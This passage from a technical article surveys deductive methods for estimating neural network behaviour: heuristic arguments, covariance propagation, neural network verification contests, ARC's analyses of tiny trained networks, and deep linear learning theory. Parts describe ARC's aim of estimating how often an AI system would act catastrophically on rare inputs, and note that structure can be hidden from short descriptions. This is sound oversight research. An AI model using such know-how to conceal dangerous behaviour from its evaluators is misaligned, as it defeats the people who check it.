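The two events are connected. If x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. But a prime x above 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 3, about equally often, and x + 2 is divisible by 3 when the remainder is 1. So the chance that x + 2 is not divisible by 3 is about one half, compared with two thirds for a random number, which lowers the estimate by a quarter. Divisibility by 5 lowers it by a further sixteenth, and so on through the primes. The corrections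 multiply to about 1.32.

Adding up 1/(ln x)² over every x below a million, which allows for primes being denser among small numbers, gives an estimate of about 6,250 twin prime pairs. The correction raises this to 8,248, and the true count is 8,169. *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes* (Brent, 2014) reports computational evidence that the random model, once corrected, fits twin primes even better than it fits the primes themselves.

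The same reasoning can fail completely. Applied to the pair x and x + 1, it predicts about N/(ln N)² pairs of consecutive primes and gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two sources of error. The estimate's own probabilities account for chance, but not for the possibility that someone finds a connection nobody had noticed.

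Observation can sometimes provide evidence of the second kind of error. By a similar argument, a³ + b³ = c³ should have infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers, with about three among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, an outcome with a probability of only about 5% under that estimate. The equation has no solutions at all, because every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones.

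Wu's example of a failure is a count of Sudoku grids. A completed grid has a digit from 1 to 9 in each of its 81 cells, and every row, column and 3 × 3 box must contain each digit once. There are 9⁸¹ ways to fill the cells, and a randomly filled row, column or box is valid with probability 9!/9⁹, or about 0.0009. Treating all 27 conditions as independent gives 9⁸¹ × (9!/9⁹)²⁷, or about 0.00003 grids, even though valid grids exist. Wu then starts from the (9!)⁹ grids in which every box is valid. A row in one of these grids is valid with probability about 0.0028, and treating the nine rows and nine columns as independent gives about 15,218 grids, while the true number is about 6.67 × 10²¹.

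Wu attributes the shortfall to correlations between the row and column conditions. Nearly all of it comes from rows that cross the same three boxes, and from columns that do the same. Three valid boxes contain each digit three times, so if two of the rows across them are valid, the third must be too, but the estimate still multiplies by 0.0028 for the third row. There are exactly 9! × 56 × 6⁶ ways to fill three boxes in a line so that all three rows are valid. Using this count for both the rows and the columns, and assuming only that rows and columns are independent of each other, gives (9! × 56 × 6⁶)⁶/(9!)⁹, or 6.66 × 10²¹, which is only 0.2% too low. Assuming independence can therefore give an answer that is wrong by 17 orders of magnitude or almost exact, depending on whether someone has first noticed the important correlation.

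Even a true and relevant fact can make such an estimate worse. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, with no reason to favour either, so that the estimate for their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the sum is −1, and the estimate is now off by 2 instead of 1. Someone can therefore skew the estimate by choosing which true facts to reveal, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof holds no matter who supplies the proof.

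Arguments of this kind are common in practice. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) cites uses in number theory, in logic puzzles with random constraints and in Conway's Game of Life. Nobody has a general rule for accepting good arguments and rejecting bad ones. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a general estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, but know of no estimator with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

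Some people doubt that there is a general rule to find. The former ARC intern who wrote *steelmanning heuristic arguments* used to think that logic and statistics were just two subjects in which simple models happen to work well, with no common theory behind them. He has since withdrawn that blanket objection, but still expects ambitious versions of the theory to fail on statements that are true but unprovable, or on circuits whose workings someone has hidden with a secret key.

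### Covariance propagation

Concrete deductive estimators exist for neural networks, even without a general theory. One is covariance propagation, which estimates a network's average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. Christiano and colleagues describe it for circuits that add and multiply, and Wu adapts it to ReLU networks. The method assumes that each input number follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It tracks the distribution of each layer's activations across all inputs at once, and summarises that distribution by the activations' means, variances and covariances. The covariance of two activations measures how far they tend to rise and fall together.

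1. At the input, every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0.
2. A layer first computes weighted sums, Ax + b. If x has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the sums have mean Aμ + b and covariance matrix AΣAᵀ. This step is exact.
3. The layer then applies ReLU. If a sum z is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of ReLU(z) is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it. Similar formulas give the new variances and covariances.
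4. The outputs of ReLU are no longer Gaussian. The method replaces their distribution with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances, which is the closest Gaussian by a standard measure called KL divergence. It then returns to step 2 for the next layer.

The formula in step 3 gives the expected results. When μ is much larger than σ, Φ is nearly 1 and φ is nearly 0, so the mean is close to μ. ReLU rarely changes the input in this case. When μ is far below zero, both terms are close to 0, and so is the mean. When μ is exactly 0, the mean is about 0.4σ, because ReLU keeps the positive half of the curve.

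For example, when the exclusive-or network receives standard Gaussian inputs, x₁ + x₂ has mean 0 and variance 2. The first hidden unit therefore receives a Gaussian with μ = 0 and σ = 1.414, and its mean activation is 0.564. The second receives the same sum minus 1, so μ is −1, and the formula gives a mean activation of −1 × 0.240 + 1.414 × 0.311 = 0.200. The output is h₁ − 2h₂, so its average is 0.165. This figure is exact apart from rounding, because the inputs to the network's ReLUs are exactly Gaussian.

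In a deeper network, the replacement in step 4 causes errors. The true h₁ is exactly zero for half of all inputs and never negative, but the Gaussian that replaces it, with mean 0.564 and standard deviation 0.826, is negative about a quarter of the time. Applying ReLU to h₁ a second time should change nothing, since h₁ has no negative values. But the method applies ReLU to the Gaussian, which sets its negative values to zero and raises the estimated mean from 0.564 to 0.69.

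Wu calls procedures of this kind deduction-projection estimators. They alternate exact steps with steps that replace a complicated intermediate result with a simpler one. Without these replacements, they would give the exact answer. These estimators are hard to classify as deductive or inductive, because the covariance of two units after ReLU has no simple formula and a program has to calculate it numerically, perhaps even by random sampling. Wu thinks this barely matters, because the calculation involves only two variables and a program can cover practically the whole range of both. With thousands of variables, it would have to generalise to regions it had not covered.

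Because tracking every covariance takes time, Christiano and colleagues also consider tracking only some of them and setting the rest to zero. This can produce impossible results. Let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, let the covariances of X with Y and of Y with Z be 0.9, and set the untracked covariance of X with Z to zero. The estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square is never negative. Here, a better default for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For more complicated patterns of missing information, Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient way to fix the problem.

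### Rare events

Sampling works worst for very rare events. Wu's example is a network that computes ReLU(x − 10) for a standard Gaussian x. The output is positive only if x is above 10, which has a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. This probability can be calculated directly from the distribution, and the formula in step 3 gives the average output, about 7.5 × 10⁻²⁵. A computer that ran a billion random inputs per second would take about four million years, on average, to find one positive output, and until then its results would be identical to those of a network that always outputs zero.

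Suppose a network shows no failures in n random runs. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p is greater than about 3/n. So a million runs without a failure let a researcher claim with 95% confidence that the rate is under 3 in a million, but they don't support a tighter bound at that confidence. The claim covers only inputs drawn in the same way as those she ran.

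ARC gives an example closer to its own concern, AI systems that behave dangerously on very few inputs. Suppose someone finds that an output is catastrophic only if three independent conditions all hold, and that each holds once in a million inputs. The catastrophe rate is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring it by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but estimating the three separate rates takes only about three million. ARC hopes that deductive estimators can do at least as well as sampling on every network and much better on highly structured ones, a hope it calls the "matching sampling principle".

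All of this depends on the three conditions actually being independent. Suppose a researcher has only assumed that they are, and when the first occurs, the other two occur with it one time in a thousand. The catastrophe rate is then about 10⁻⁹, a billion times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would very probably show no sign of it. When events are too rare to sample, researchers can't use sampling to check the assumption of independence either.

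Covariance propagation has the same weakness. In the exclusive-or network, h₁ exceeds 10 whenever x₁ + x₂ does, which happens with a probability of about 7.7 × 10⁻¹³. The Gaussian that replaces h₁ for the next layer gives 1.5 × 10⁻³⁰, which is too low by a factor of more than 10¹⁷. The Gaussian has the same mean and variance as h₁, but the probability of a rare event depends on the tail, where the two distributions differ greatly. So ReLU(x − 10) shows what a deductive estimate can achieve when every step is exact. Deeper networks require approximations that stay accurate in the tails.

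### Where experiments on the internals belong

Researchers who alter a network's activations can learn things that no amount of sampling its outputs would show. In the first section, an experimenter held h₂ at zero in the exclusive-or network and saw the output for (1, 1) change from 0 to 2. That run is an exact calculation, and it shows that the network's answer to (1, 1) depends on h₂, which is a fact about the middle level in Christiano and colleagues' picture.

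Her conclusion that h₂ handles the case where both inputs are on is inductive, though, because she extended it from four input pairs to all the others. It is also wrong for some pairs, such as (1.5, 0). Only one input is on there, but h₂ is 0.5, and holding h₂ at zero raises the output from 0.5 to 1.5. As the algebra showed, h₂ affects the output exactly when the inputs add up to more than 1.

A wider range of inputs would have exposed this mistake, but interventions can also miss rare events. If an explanation survives interventions on 10,000 random inputs, exceptions to it could still occur on up to about 3 inputs in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues accordingly class interpretability as uncertain and open to revision, like their own heuristic arguments. In their scheme, an interpretability explanation is meant for people to understand, while a heuristic argument is meant for a machine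 to check. ARC expects that a full explanation of a network could be as large as the network itself and just as hard for a person to read, so it would fail the test of graspability even if it passed the others.

An experiment can still contribute to a deductive estimate. In the less computationally intensive version of covariance propagation, a person only has to supply a list of which pairs of activations to track covariances for. An experimenter could make that list by intervening on activations and noting which ones affect each other. The estimate would still be deductive, because the algorithm would calculate the covariances from the weights and not from her experiments. If she missed an important pair, the estimate would be worse, and the calculation might not reveal the omission.

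## How far deduction has got with trained networks

A proof about a trained network can cover infinitely many inputs, which sampling cannot do. Researchers in formal verification build programs, called verifiers, that search for such proofs. The most common question is whether a small change to an input could change the network's answer. For a photograph that a network labels "cat", a verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same for every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. It also looks for a counterexample.

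### Proving that a label cannot change

The exclusive-or network of the first section can show the method. Suppose an output above 0.5 counts as "yes", and each input may differ by up to 0.1 from its value in (1, 0). The sum of the inputs then lies between 0.8 and 1.2. So h₁ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and h₂, which receives the sum minus 1, lies between 0 and 0.2. The output, h₁ − 2h₂, is therefore at least 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. This bound doesn't prove that the network always answers "yes", because 0.4 would count as "no". The bound is loose because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both.

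The verifier can now split the problem into two cases. If h₂ is off, the output equals h₁, which is at least 0.8. If h₂ is on, the sum is at least 1, so h₁ is at least 1 and the output is at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Both figures are above 0.5, so the answer is "yes" for every allowed input. This procedure is called branch and bound. The best current tools also compute tighter bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the input, and they work on many cases at once on graphics processors.

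Any unit that could be either on or off may need a split, and each split can double the number of cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a computer can quickly confirm that a counterexample exists, given the right list of which units are on. With that list fixed, the network is linear, and finding a suitable input is a routine calculation. It also means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every other problem whose answers are quick to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

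Any 3-SAT problem can be translated into a verification problem for a ReLU network. A 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every condition in a list, where a typical condition is "a or not b or c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, this condition fails only when a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0. A unit that computes ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is 0 when a is 0 or 1 and positive in between, so requiring it to be zero rules out fractional values. An input with every value between 0 and 1 that makes all of these quantities zero is therefore a solution to the 3-SAT problem, and a verifier that was always fast would solve every 3-SAT problem fast.

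This result is about the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on a contest among 13 verifiers that included 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems in much this way, with up to 100 variables. Four of the tools answered all 100 correctly. Over the whole of the contest's main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, either with a proof or with a counterexample. The networks varied a great deal in size:

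| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Questions | Settled by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision warnings (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Generated camera images (cGAN) | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 95% |
| Photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% |
| Photographs in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |

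The original attempts to answer these questions about the aircraft networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now answer all of them within a limit of about two minutes per question.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The lattice networks have only two inputs and mostly zero weights, so a tool can handle one with 67 million parameters more easily than an image classifier with 3 million. The largest network in the contest, VGGNet16, has 138 million. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the questions about it range from a change to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values. The contest also includes image classifiers built as transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Their designers limited them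 to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because transformers are hard to verify.

Developers can also train a network in a way that makes later proofs easier, but this lowers its accuracy. One network trained this way correctly labelled 83.5% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. α,β-CROWN proved that 66.0% of the test images keep their correct label when every pixel may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255, and it ran out of time on another 6.6%. When the developers trained the same kind of network for changes of up to 8 steps, it labelled only 57.2% correctly, and the tool certified 35.5%.

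The proofs are also only as reliable as the software. When a tool reports a counterexample, the organisers check it by running the network on it, but they have no such check when a tool reports that a property holds. One tool gave 94 wrong answers in the main track, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Ladner and colleagues want tools to produce proofs that others can check, as a longer-term goal. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers when they run networks.

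A proof of this kind may not explain how the network works. The proof above shows that the output stays over 0.5 near (1, 0), but it doesn't show that the network computes exclusive-or. A network that answers "cat" to every image would pass every test of this sort. On the five tests, a verifier's proof gives an excellent error bound, but its scope is one small neighbourhood of one input, and for a large network its reason is a long list of cases. The list also depends on how the function is written. ReluSplitter, a program in the contest, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

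### A network with ten parameters

ARC instead asks for a deductive estimate of how well a network does on average. Its *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, collects very small trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, that perform simple tasks on short lists of numbers. For ARC, explaining such a network means estimating its accuracy from its structure. Even a crude estimate counts, such as an accuracy of 10% for a network that has to choose among ten positions, though that is a bad estimate.

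The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent, which means that they read the list one number at a time and update a set of hidden units at each step. If h is the list of hidden activations and x the next number, the update is

new h = ReLU(Ah + Bx),

where A and B hold the weights and h starts at zero. After the last number, a third set of weights turns h into one score per position, and the position with the highest score is the answer.

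The smallest network that ARC analyzes takes two numbers, x₀ and x₁, and has two hidden units. It has ten weights: two in B, four in A and four for the scores. Its task is to find the position of the second-largest number, which is the smaller of the two. So Δ, the second position's score minus the first's, should be positive when x₀ > x₁ and negative when x₀ < x₁. When the inputs are standard Gaussian numbers, Δ has the wrong sign for about one pair in 13,000.

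Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the network's function unchanged, so ARC first rescales the weights to make the two in B equal to 1 and −1. After this rescaling, each hidden unit has a negative effect on itself, with a weight between −1 and 0, and a positive effect on the other unit, with a weight of at least 1. Each unit raises one score and lowers the other.

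This pattern is nearly enough to derive the behaviour. Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, the hidden activations are x₀ and 0. After the second, they are

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and h₂ = ReLU(rx₀ − x₁),

where p is between 0 and 1 and r is at least 1. The difference Δ is a positive multiple of h₂ minus a positive multiple of h₁. This leaves three cases:

- If x₁ is below px₀, only h₂ is on. Δ is positive, which is correct, because x₁ is the smaller number.
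- If x₁ is above rx₀, only h₁ is on. Δ is negative, which is also correct.
- If x₁ is between px₀ and rx₀, both are on, and Δ = a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ for two positive numbers a₀ and a₁. The answer is always right only if a₀ and a₁ are equal.

A negative x₀ gives three similar cases. So the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and Δ is linear on each. Mistakes can happen only in the two wedges that contain the line x₀ = x₁. ARC found that a₀ and a₁ agree to about one part in 2¹¹, or 2,048, in those two wedges.

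The error rate follows from geometry. In these two wedges, the network changes its answer along a line with slope a₀/a₁ instead of 1. If the slope is off by a small amount δ, the line turns by an angle of about δ/2 on each side of the origin, so the inputs with wrong answers fill a total angle of about δ. Pairs of standard Gaussian numbers are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin, so the error rate is about δ/2π, or 1 in 12,868 for δ = 1/2,048. That is very close to the rate ARC measured by running the network.

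This derivation passes most of the five tests. It covers every pair of numbers, explains the network's successes and failures, and is simple enough for a person to follow. It also shows what would happen with different weights. If both weights on the diagonal of A are −1, the other two are 1, and the score weights are all 1 or −1 in the same pattern, then Δ is exactly 2(x₀ − x₁) and the network never makes a mistake. ARC built this network by hand.

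### Two ways to score an explanation

ARC judges such estimates in two ways. One is surprise accounting, which aims to measure how much coincidence remains once someone has the explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of correctly calling one coin toss. The total is one bit for each fact about the weights in the explanation that could equally well have gone the other way, plus the surprise of whatever the explanation leaves unexplained about the network's accuracy.

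For the ten-parameter network, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in A is larger or smaller than 1 in size. It adds 4 bits for checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in the four wedges away from the line x₀ = x₁. The near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two wedges costs 11 bits each, since a match to one part in 2¹¹ is about as unlikely as 11 correct calls. The calculation predicts the error rate almost exactly, so nothing is left over, and the total is about 40 bits. (The 4 bits look like double counting. In those four wedges, the comparison comes out as it does because of the sizes of the weights in A, which ARC has already paid for. Without them the total is 36.)

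ARC compares this total with how much selection training applied to the weights. If only one in 2⁴⁰ random settings of the weights did as well as the trained one, training would have supplied 40 bits of selection. An explanation counts as a full understanding if its surprise is no greater than the selection, because training then accounts for every coincidence the explanation relies on. ARC says 40 bits "plausibly" matches the selection in this case, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC did not measure the selection, so its claim of full understanding depends partly on judgement.

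Like the simpler score in the previous section, surprise accounting penalises explanations that only list cases. Six wedges are few enough to check one by one. In a deeper network, the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth, and checking them all would soon take more bits than writing down the weights. The number of bits in the weights is also an upper limit on how much selection training can have supplied. So ARC would not count a piece-by-piece check of a deep network as understanding it, even though the result would be exact.

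The other measure, error against compute, tests whether a deductive estimate comes closer to the true accuracy than random sampling does with the same amount of calculation. If a network's accuracy is 95.3%, the average over 10,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.2 percentage points, so a deductive estimate that takes as long as 10,000 runs has to do at least as well. For the ten-parameter network, a handful of operations gave an estimate that sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights and averages the squared error over many altered networks.

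### From 32 parameters to 432

The next network reads three numbers and has four hidden units and 32 parameters. It is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, checking every linear piece would be too clumsy, so ARC's researchers looked for approximate symmetries in the weights that let them treat several pieces as one. Their method roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure than with the first. They also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

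The next network reads ten numbers with 16 hidden units, and its accuracy is 95.3%. It has 432 parameters, and ARC has put substantial effort into it without fully understanding it, though part of it is very clear. Two of the hidden units, numbered 2 and 4, receive almost nothing from the other 14, and their weights are close to 1, 0 or −1. At each step, unit 2 becomes the sum of the previous values of units 2 and 4, and unit 4 becomes ReLU(x minus that sum). If the list begins 3, 1, 5, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 3), then (3, 0), then (3, 2). The sum of the two is always the largest number so far, or zero if none has been positive. Unit 4 holds the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum, or zero if it didn't.

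Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 computes how far the latest number is below the largest so far. Units 6 and 1 do nearly the same, but unit 6 ignores the number just before the latest, and unit 1 ignores the number before that. A maximum that leaves out one position is useful for this task because it equals the second-largest number if the omitted position held the largest, and the overall maximum otherwise. ARC's researchers used this idea to build a network with 22 hidden units that computes all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time.

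But the trained network has only 16 hidden units, so it can't be working in quite that way. Most of the remaining 11 units have dense connections, and ARC has not matched them to anything in the handmade version. The descriptions of the first five are also approximate, and the errors grow as one unit builds on another. So although ARC has a convincing account of five units, it can't yet adequately estimate the network's accuracy. It would regard an estimate that matched random sampling as a major breakthrough, and has posed the problem as a public challenge.

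This result is sobering because the network has only 432 parameters, few enough to print on one page, and a computer can run it millions of times in moments. Verifiers handle networks thousands of times larger, but they need only a bound near one input, whereas ARC wants an average over all inputs that accounts for the network's mistakes as well as its successes. The result also shows that a plausible explanation can be far from complete. Decoding five units would be a respectable finding in most interpretability work, and how much it leaves out becomes clear only when the explanation has to produce a number.

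### The matching sampling principle

The previous section mentioned the matching sampling principle as a hope. Stated more exactly, the principle is that for any kind of network there is a deductive method that, given suitable advice about a particular network, estimates that network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same time.

In symbols, let M(c, x) be the output of a network with parameters θ, where the input has two parts, a context c and the rest, x. For each context, let μ(c) be the average output over random x, and σ²(c) the variance. ARC conjectures that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π whose length is at most proportional to that of θ, such that for every tolerance ε:

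1. G(θ, π, c, ε) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. The average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² is at most ε² times the average over c of σ²(c).
3. G is mechanistic, ARC's word for deductive.

The right-hand side of the second condition is the squared error of random sampling, since averaging 1/ε² runs multiplies the variance by ε². The context prevents the explanation from simply stating the answer, as it could if G had to estimate only one number. A short explanation cannot contain the answers for many possible contexts. ARC acknowledges that the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement, because the third condition has no formal definition.

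ARC conjectures that deduction can match sampling because large deviations from the default guess need a cause. Take a circuit with 100 input bits whose average output is 0.49, although a simple argument predicts 0.5. Among 2¹⁰⁰ unrelated outputs, a gap of that size would practically never arise by chance. The cause might be that only the first ten bits matter, and 49% of their 1,024 combinations happen to give 1. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, because G can run the 1,024 cases itself. If G has time for only 512 of them, it will do only slightly better than sampling, so ARC doesn't conjecture that deduction always beats sampling.

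An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the conjecture, in which another program monitors the network's training and builds the explanation along the way, in about the time that training takes. The conjecture is very ambitious in either version, and *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) itself calls it bold. It would imply, for instance, that one could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

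The principle does not mention a human reader. ARC wants these estimates so that it can find out how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, and train the system until the estimate is low enough. This requires a number, which an algorithm can compute from an explanation that no person could follow. ARC doubts that anyone could read a full explanation, so requiring a readable one would mean accepting a partial one. ARC describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'".

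### Rare outputs and random networks

Catastrophes should be rare, so ARC is especially interested in estimating low probabilities. In 2025 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested several methods of estimating how often small transformer language models would produce a particular unlikely token on random inputs. One group of methods fitted a simple distribution to the model's internal activations and calculated the chance of the rare token from the tail of that distribution. These methods did better than naive sampling but worse than importance sampling, which deliberately looks for inputs that produce the token and then corrects the estimate for that selection. The methods that fitted a distribution were also only partly deductive, because they took the activations from sampled inputs.

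Deduction has since clearly outperformed sampling, but on untrained networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues at ARC studied ordinary layered networks whose weights are independent random numbers, so the networks perform no task. The problem is to estimate a given network's average output over Gaussian inputs from its weights, without running it.

Their method extends covariance propagation by also tracking higher-order cumulants, which measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. For example, a third-order cumulant measures the lopsidedness that ReLU creates when it sets the negative half of a Gaussian to zero. In a wide random network, different units are only weakly related, so these departures are small and a few orders are enough. If a network has n units per layer and the method tracks cumulants up to order K, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ as n grows.

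Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and high enough accuracy, the best version of the method needs about n times less computation than sampling for the same error. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which exclude ReLU, so they tested ReLU networks by experiment. They compared the method's estimates with averages over about 17 billion random inputs. With 256 units per layer, the method was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, it was less efficient than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. These efficiency comparisons are based on the number of arithmetic operations. In running time, the method is often slower than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the code.

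The advantage was larger for rare outputs. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a step function that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a small probability. They gave sampling 5,695 runs, and with that many it is nearly useless for probabilities much below 1 in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, their method had a relative error below 30% at probabilities 100 times smaller than 1 in 5,695, and it remained better than every alternative they tried until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times smaller. The extra cumulants help here with the tails, where plain covariance propagation failed on the exclusive-or network.

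None of this carries over directly to trained networks. The method requires departures from a Gaussian to be small and the lowest orders to matter most, and random weights ensure both. Training can make one particular high-order relation among a few units essential to the output, as with the pair of units that keeps the running maximum in the 432-parameter network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimate after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

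There is a little evidence on how much harder deduction is for trained networks than for random ones. Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the imitator stops being random as soon as it begins to learn. ARC has also worked on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained, and reports substantial progress but no solution.

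One idea is to treat trained weights as a mixture of structure and randomness. The advice would describe the structure, and the estimator would handle the rest as it now handles random networks. ARC doubts that this works as stated, because a network could begin by scrambling its own weights in a way that hides the structure from any short description. Wu and colleagues think it likely that an estimator for trained networks will need a record of the training, because it may be impossible to tell from the final weights which patterns came from training and which are accidents.

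## Mathematical theories of learning and the simplifications they need

If trained weights can't be understood without a record of how they arose, as Wu and colleagues suspect, then a theory of training might help. Such a theory is also deductive, but it covers a whole class of networks instead of one finished network. Theorists start from what a designer chooses (the form of the network, the data, the loss, the learning rule and the size of the random starting weights) and try to derive how any network of that kind will change during training. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) see complexity as the main obstacle, because so many weights affect one another.

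*Neural networks* (2023) describes the "gold standard" as an exact solution for the training and test error at every moment, for networks of any depth and data of any structure. Nobody has such a solution, so theorists solve simplified networks and then check how closely real networks behave like them.

### Networks without the non-linear step

A stack of layers without the non-linear step reduces to a single layer, but it trains differently from one because the layers are multiplied together and gradient descent adjusts each separately. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out the resulting learning dynamics.

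The smallest case has one input x, one hidden unit and one output, with weights a and b, so the output is abx. Suppose the right answer is always sx and the loss is ½(s − ab)². If the training steps are very small, the weights move smoothly, and with suitable units of time they obey

a′ = b(s − ab) and b′ = a(s − ab).

If both weights start at the same small value, they stay equal, and their product u = ab obeys

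u′ = 2u(s − u).

Biologists use this equation to model a population that grows until it runs out of room. Its solution is u = s/(1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st)), where u₀ is the starting value. For s = 1 and a start of one millionth, u is below 10% of its final value until time 5.8, passes one half at 6.9 and is above 90% by 8.0. A single layer with one weight w follows w′ = s − w instead, so it improves immediately and gets halfway by time 0.7. The two-layer network has a plateau because the slope for each weight contains the other weight as a factor, so both weights change slowly while they are tiny.

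For larger networks, Saxe and colleagues split the correlations between inputs and correct outputs into "modes". A mode pairs a pattern across the inputs with a pattern across the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the data. If the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally, and the starting weights line up with the modes, the modes don't interact. Each follows the equation above with its own s, and the time the network takes to learn it is roughly inversely proportional to s.

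Suppose a linear network with four hidden units has to learn some properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, with a separate input for each. The canary and the salmon can move, and the oak and the rose have roots. Each also has one property of its own, such as "can fly" for the canary and "can swim" for the salmon. The data have two modes of strength √3, one for what the animals share and one for what the plants share, and two modes of strength 1, one for the difference within each pair. Starting from one millionth again, the strong modes are 99% complete at time 5.5, while the weak ones are only 6% complete. The output for "can move" is then nearly right, but the outputs for "can fly" and "can swim" are close to one half for both the canary and the salmon. Further training removes this mistake. According to *Neural networks*, Saxe and others used deep linear networks in 2019 to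 explain how infants' concepts gradually divide into finer ones and why semantic illusions occur along the way.

Saxe and colleagues tested the equation on 32 items arranged in a five-level tree, with 1,000 features each. They simulated linear networks that started from small random weights, which do not line up with the modes, and networks with tanh, an S-shaped non-linear function. The equation approximated the learning curves of both reasonably well. They caution that the match for the tanh networks probably depends on the problem, and they would not expect their solutions to stay accurate once a network leaves the range where tanh is nearly a straight line.

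Saxe and colleagues also used the equations to study depth. They derived that if the weights start in line with the modes, even an infinitely deep linear network needs only a finite number of extra training steps compared with a shallow one. When they trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers from such weights on images of handwritten digits, the number of steps did level off as depth increased. It kept growing with the usual random starting weights, but not with random orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) extends exact results to linear networks of any depth and width, and again relies on experiments to show that the results are relevant to non-linear networks.

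At least one of these results does carry over to networks with ReLU. In the two-weight network, a² and b² both change at the rate 2ab(s − ab), so a² − b² stays constant throughout training. This happens because doubling a and halving b leaves the output unchanged. ReLU units have the same symmetry, which ARC used to rescale the weights of its ten-parameter network. Simon and colleagues report that theorists have derived similar constants for ReLU networks. These quantities stay exactly constant when training steps are infinitely small, and change slightly in ordinary training, in ways theorists can predict.

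### Infinitely wide networks

Another simplification keeps the non-linear step but gives every hidden layer infinitely many units. This makes the mathematics easier for the same reason that a gas is easier to describe than a few dozen molecules.

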